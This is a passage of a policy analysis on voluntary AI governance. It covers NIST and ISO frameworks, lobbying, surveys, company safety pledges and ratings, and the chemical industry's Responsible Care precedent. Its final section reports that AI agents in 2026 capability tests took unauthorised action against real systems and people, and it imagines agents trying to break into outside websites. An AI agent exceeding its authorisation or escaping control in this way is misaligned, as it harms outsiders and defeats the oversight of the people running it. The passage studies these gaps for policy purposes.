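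Insurance is further along. In December 2023 the association of US state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin on how insurers use AI, which many states have since issued. Under the bulletin, an insurer's programme for managing AI may "adopt, incorporate, or rely upon, in whole or in part" an outside framework, and the example given is the AI RMF. The bulletin also calls for insurers to seek contract terms that let them audit their AI suppliers or see an auditor's report. If an insurer uses Alder's model to help set prices, Alder may therefore have to give that insurer records in NIST's format, even though the bulletin does not apply to Alder.

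Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers of AI systems for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. How much such terms require depends on their wording. It would be hard for Alder to breach a clause requiring it to "align with the NIST AI RMF", because the framework leaves so much to each organisation. Buyers can easily check compliance with a clause requiring Alder to hand over its error rates before each update, and that clause need not mention NIST. The framework is most useful to a buyer as a list of things to ask for. A bank or a federal agency can insist on getting them, but a shop like Dogwood will usually have to accept Alder's standard terms.

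Colorado's new law limits how contracts can shift liability for discrimination. Suppose Cedar's contract requires an employer to cover Cedar's losses if a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. That clause is generally void to the extent that the losses result from Cedar's own acts.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the tables that connect frameworks

A company that sells to an insurer, the Pentagon and a French hospital may have to give them the same information in three formats. NIST publishes tables, called crosswalks, that match parts of the AI RMF to other texts. One from January 2023 compares the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI with the OECD's principles. Most of the characteristics have an obvious counterpart, such as "safe" and "secure and resilient", which correspond to the OECD's principle of robustness, security and safety. The OECD's principle of inclusive growth and well-being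 has no close counterpart because NIST's list describes AI systems, while the OECD's principles also address the economy.

The match with ISO/IEC 42001 is more valuable because companies can be certified against that standard. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023. It requires a company to run a management system for AI, with policies, roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. An independent body audits the company and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Amazon's cloud business received one in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

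Suppose Dogwood has finished its work on the chatbot under the AI RMF and a customer now wants the ISO certificate. Its records would match up roughly like this:

| What Dogwood already has | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A named manager responsible for the chatbot | Govern 2.1 | Clause 5.3, on roles |
| Written tolerances for errors | Map 1.5 | Clause 6.1.2, on assessing risk |
| The results of both tests | Measure 2 | Control A.6.2.4, on verification |
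| A plan for reading chats after release | Manage 4.1 | Control A.6.2.6, on monitoring |

If the audit needed 60 documents, Dogwood already had 40 of them, and each took a day to write, the table would save it 40 days of work. These numbers are invented, but any company that answers to several customers would save work in the same way. Dogwood would still have to add things the AI RMF does not spell out, such as a programme of internal audits. The tables match texts by subject, not by strictness, so a row that links two texts does not prove that satisfying one satisfies the other.

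The certificate also does not prove that a product is safe. The company chooses which parts of its business the audit covers, and it may leave out any of the 38 controls in the standard's annex if it can justify the omission. An auditor could fail Dogwood for having no written tolerance for dangerous advice, but probably not for setting that tolerance at ten dangerous answers a month. Still, a court or a customer can check a certificate, unlike a company's claim that it uses the AI RMF. In Texas, ISO/IEC 42001 would very likely count as another recognised framework, and a certified company should find it easier to prove that it complied.

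### Do companies write their own rules?

Companies help to draft NIST's guidance and ISO's standards, and they helped to design the OECD's questionnaire. If legislators and buyers make these texts binding, companies will have helped to write the rules they are judged by. The worry is that companies will keep out anything that would cost them much.

One common reply is that the drafting is open. This is fairly convincing for NIST, which takes comments from anyone, but less so for ISO, where most committee members are experts who work for companies.

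Elected legislators decide whether to use a text at all, but the same companies lobby them. Hall & Evans, a Colorado law firm that lobbies for insurers, says in its *2024 End of Session Report* (2024) that it and others got most of the insurance industry exempted from Colorado's 2024 act. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, claims credit for several amendments in its own *2024 End of Session Report* (2024). According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, business groups in California opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. To meet such objections, legislators dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later analysis by the committee. The audits were the part of the bill that would have tested whether a company's account of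 its own standards was true.

These changes helped companies more than any softening of the AI RMF could have. In Colorado, companies that disliked the 2024 act had little reason to fight over the contents of NIST's framework, because they could try to remove the duty that made the framework matter. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the group that negotiated the replacement included consumer advocates as well as technology companies. Texas has told its new AI council to look for regulatory capture, though the council can only make recommendations.

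Companies' lobbying against AI rules also sometimes fails. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked for a veto, and Illinois now requires the audits that California dropped.

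## What the evidence says about changes in company behaviour

Voluntary guidance does good only if companies behave differently because of it. Many companies have joined these bodies or say they follow their guidance, and a few have clearly changed a procedure, but nobody has shown that AI does less harm as a result. In the closest precedent, a chemical industry programme, members polluted no less than similar companies outside it, and third-party audits later made no measurable difference.

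### From joining to causing less harm

People who argue about voluntary schemes often run together four claims about a company. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | An example with Birch, the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| It joined | A membership list or a signature | Birch belongs to NIST's consortium |
| It says it follows a text | A public statement or a survey answer | Birch reports that it uses the AI RMF |
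| It changed a procedure | Records from before and after, or an outsider who saw the change | Birch now holds back a model that fails a test, which it did not do last year |
| It causes less harm | Harm rates for members and similar non-members, before and after joining | Birch's incidents fall faster than those of similar companies outside the scheme |

A company can reach any row of the table without reaching the next. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had promised the White House, among other things, to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information. All 16 had kept that promise because they belonged to NIST's consortium. But only seven got credit for a forum in which members share information about risks, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, and only OpenAI and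 Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

Most of the evidence on GPAI and PAI belongs in the second row, because companies wrote their own reports to the OECD and their own case studies for PAI, and nobody checked either. The flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed after government testers found them belong in the third row.

### Surveys of companies that use AI

A third of organisations say that NIST's AI RMF influences their decisions about responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI. The figure comes from a survey of about 500 organisations that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents had direct responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk management or investment, as McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) explains, so they were more likely than most managers to have heard of the framework. None were in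 China. They could name several influences:

| Influence | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| The EU's data protection law | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST's AI RMF | 33% |
| The OECD's AI principles | 16% |

The two binding laws rank highest in the survey. A year earlier, 21 per cent of respondents chose the OECD's principles, but the survey did not yet offer the ISO standard or the AI RMF as answers, and some respondents may have switched to those.

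"Influence" could mean anything from a full programme like Dogwood's to one meeting about the framework. McKinsey also scored organisations' progress on responsible AI in general, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, so a typical organisation was still building the practices into its work.

An older survey found a higher figure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, got just over 500 responses from its members between May and July 2023, and 42 per cent said they used the AI RMF to manage AI risk (*Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, 2024). The gap between the two surveys probably does not reflect a fall in use, because they put different questions to different people. The 42 per cent is also hard to take at face value, since the framework was less than six months old and many of those who said they used it had presumably only begun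 to read it.

Surveys of specific practices show less favourable results. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the more than 1,200 businesses surveyed by the insurance broker Gallagher had no formal framework for managing AI risks, NIST's or any other. Dogwood first decided who could switch off its chatbot, but in ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56 per cent of more than 3,400 auditors, security staff and similar professionals did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

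The surveys offer only opinions about harm. A quarter of McKinsey's respondents thought that their policies on responsible AI had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. But the share of organisations that reported any incident stayed at 8 per cent, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Eight per cent of 500 organisations is only 40, so this rise may be due to chance. Nobody seems to have compared the incident records of companies that use the AI RMF with those of similar companies that don't, which would be more useful.

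### What companies promised the White House

Wang and colleagues made the most careful study of AI companies' promises. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

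| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Signed in July 2023 (7) | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8) | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum (6) | 74% |
| Not members (10) | 41% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual company scores it reports average 17.) A low score here may just mean that a company sensibly keeps its security secret. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a zero means the researchers found no public proof, and the company may still have kept its word.

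The scores cannot show whether signing changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed or scored similar companies that never did. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' lead is more likely to reflect how they already worked, which was roughly what the commitments describe, than the two extra months they had to act. Both groups had more than 15 months. It is similarly hard to tell whether the Frontier Model Forum changed its founders' behaviour, because they are among the richest developers and already had safety teams when they founded it.

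### Do developers keep their own safety policies?

The largest developers have also published policies for dangerous models, which state what the companies will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Many had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had such a policy, and more than half of them had announced theirs in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This is one of the better signs that a voluntary promise can get companies to produce something, although California and the EU were also beginning to require such policies.

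It is mostly unknown whether the companies follow their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that outside checks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Researchers have instead graded what the policies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this is a harsh standard for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies' own choices account for much of the shortfall.

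Compliance is hard to judge because the policies are loosely worded. Most say that the company "may consider" a drastic step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate". None of the 12 policies commits the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

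Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This resembles the earlier example, in which testing makes sense for Alder only if Birch will probably test too. The change is therefore some evidence that the companies see themselves in that kind of game, and that no existing venue has given them enough confidence in each other. The index's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

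### Ratings before and after

The index is also the closest thing to a regular before-and-after comparison. Seven experts grade companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the grades alongside whether each company submitted a Hiroshima report to the OECD in 2026 and whether it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Reported to the OECD | Agreement with CAISI |
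|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes (Google) | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | No | No |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Not eligible | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not eligible | No |
| xAI | D | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Not eligible | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | No | No |

Four of the eight companies with two grades got worse and one improved. The three that reported to the OECD average 2.3 points on the American scale, where a C is worth 2, and the three that could have reported but didn't average 0.8. This large gap can't be credited to the OECD, because the index rewards openness, and a company that likes to publish will both score well and report. The three that reported were also ahead before the 2026 reports came out. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall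 short of public commitments* (2025) described a growing divide between them and the rest.

xAI is the clearest case of membership without much behind it. It signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, and in July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. PAI's partner list is no better as a guide, since Anthropic has the highest grade and is not on it.

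There are some reasons to doubt the grades too. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and its reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, which probably lowered their grades. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, which anyone can download. Small changes between editions mean little, but it is harder to dismiss a fall from D to F, or four leading companies retreating from the same kind of promise.

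### What happened in the chemical industry

AI's voluntary schemes are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on harm, but the chemical industry's are old enough to measure. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to cut pollution and submitted a yearly assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive. At first nobody outside the companies had to check these assessments, and members faced no penalty for failing.

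The first major study was King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In one analysis, members cut pollution more slowly than other companies. In another, which controlled more fully for differences between the two groups, the programme had no clear effect.

Members may differ from other companies for reasons unrelated to the programme, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using the fact that companies join as a whole, while pollution happens at individual plants. If political pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants of non-members comes much closer to showing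 the effect of membership.

Membership did not reduce pollution. The final estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. An earlier version with fewer plants found an increase only in some calculations, so the evidence that pollution rose is weaker than the evidence that it did not fall. That version also suggested that companies that found it hard to cut pollution were more likely to join, which counts against the assumption that careful firms sign up first.

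Members did benefit from the programme. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that government inspectors made fewer planned visits to them, and possibly gentler ones. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that once the programme existed, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others, so a scheme can evidently protect an industry's reputation without making its plants cleaner.

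The association tried to remedy this by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. Most critics of AI's voluntary schemes propose the same remedy. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change at members' facilities with the change elsewhere. They found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) made a similar comparison of emissions at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on average.

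This does not prove that the audits were useless, because serious accidents are rare and a modest improvement could be too small to see in the data. But a likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors mainly checked whether a company had the right management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors and those who review Anthropic's procedures do the same for AI. CAISI's tests measure how AI models behave, which makes them more promising than a certificate, provided that somebody acts on the results.

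The industry's own figures look much better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that its members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017. The council gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so the fall is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Pollution fell by about 4 per cent a year across all plants, members and non-members together, in the years that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied. The same problem will arise when AI companies report their own progress to PAI's planned hub.

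### Why companies label AI-made media

When a company behaves better after joining one of these bodies, membership may have caused the change, careful companies may have been more likely to join, or laws and public pressure may have led all companies to change. If membership caused it, members should change after they join and similar outsiders should not. If careful companies were more likely to join, members should already have been behaving better than outsiders before they joined. If laws or public pressure caused it, members and outsiders should change at about the same time, probably around a deadline or a scandal.

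Labelling AI-made media is a useful practice to test because many companies have adopted it. Eight of the 16 companies in the White House study made models that produce images, video or audio. They scored 84 per cent on average for marking or tracing such content, their highest average for any commitment. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the group behind C2PA, the standard for recording a file's origin, and all six got full marks. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, had no connection with the group and scored lower, with Apple scoring zero.

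Signing PAI's framework explains little of this pattern. Amazon never signed it but got the same full marks as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which did. Signing the White House commitments explains no more, since Apple signed those and did not get full marks, although it had signed only five months before the scoring ended.

The second explanation fits some companies. Adobe and Microsoft were going to label AI content anyway, as they had helped to found the C2PA group in 2021, two years before PAI published its framework and before anyone had made a promise to the White House. Law is a weaker explanation for this period, because the EU's labelling rule did not yet apply to anyone at the end of 2024, though companies could see it coming. Public pressure mattered at Meta, which changed its labels after its Oversight Board and its users complained.

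The C2PA group probably deserves some of the credit for companies labelling their content. A label in a file is useless unless other companies' software can read it, so even a company that wants to label its content needs a shared format. PAI publicised C2PA's format and may have brought in a few smaller firms. Without PAI, the large developers would probably have labelled about as much as they do now.

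The explanation is different for early access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers in the White House study, agreed in August 2024 to let NIST's centre test their models, so here careful firms did go first. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI waited another 21 months. The centre existed throughout, so it cannot explain why they signed in May 2026. Pressure from the alarm over Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a much better explanation, and the only one of the three that fits xAI. Still, the centre made this kind of access possible, because none of the five could have given it to the government without an agency that had the staff to use it.

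### What the agent incidents of 2026 exposed

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests of their capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. This doesn't imply a general rate of about two per run, because there may have been many other runs in which nothing happened.

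These agents got out of control even though the organisations running them were closely involved in AI safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic take part in most of the voluntary schemes and get the best grades in the ratings, and the British institute's main job is testing models.

One reason is that voluntary coordination had focused on release. The agreements with CAISI, Trump's 30-day review and PAI's checklists all rest on the assumption that a developer will find the danger in testing and deal with it before the public is exposed. In these cases, the testing itself exposed the public. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had come close to identifying this problem when they advised OpenAI, on evidence gathered up to 3 June, to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely rather than afterwards. NIST published its practices for agents that escape control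 in October, three months after the disclosures.

Reporting was another gap, and the law does little better than the voluntary schemes. Schwab and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison of California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, note that neither requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Suppose one company's agents try to break into ten outside websites in a month and fail each time. The company does not have to tell anyone. If a second company's agents are doing the same, each company sees only half of a pattern that both would want to know about. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share this kind of information, but outsiders cannot tell whether they shared it in time to be useful.

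The disclosures count somewhat in favour of voluntary norms, because a company that wanted only to look good would have kept quiet. They also make companies harder to compare, because a developer that published nothing in July may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or hidden them. No one can count the incidents that shared guidance prevented. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but people also used AI far more, and journalists were paying closer attention.

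Researchers could tell that Responsible Care had failed because US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. There is no such register for AI. Researchers won't be able to repeat the chemical studies for AI until all developers, including those outside any programme, have to report escapes and near misses on the same terms.
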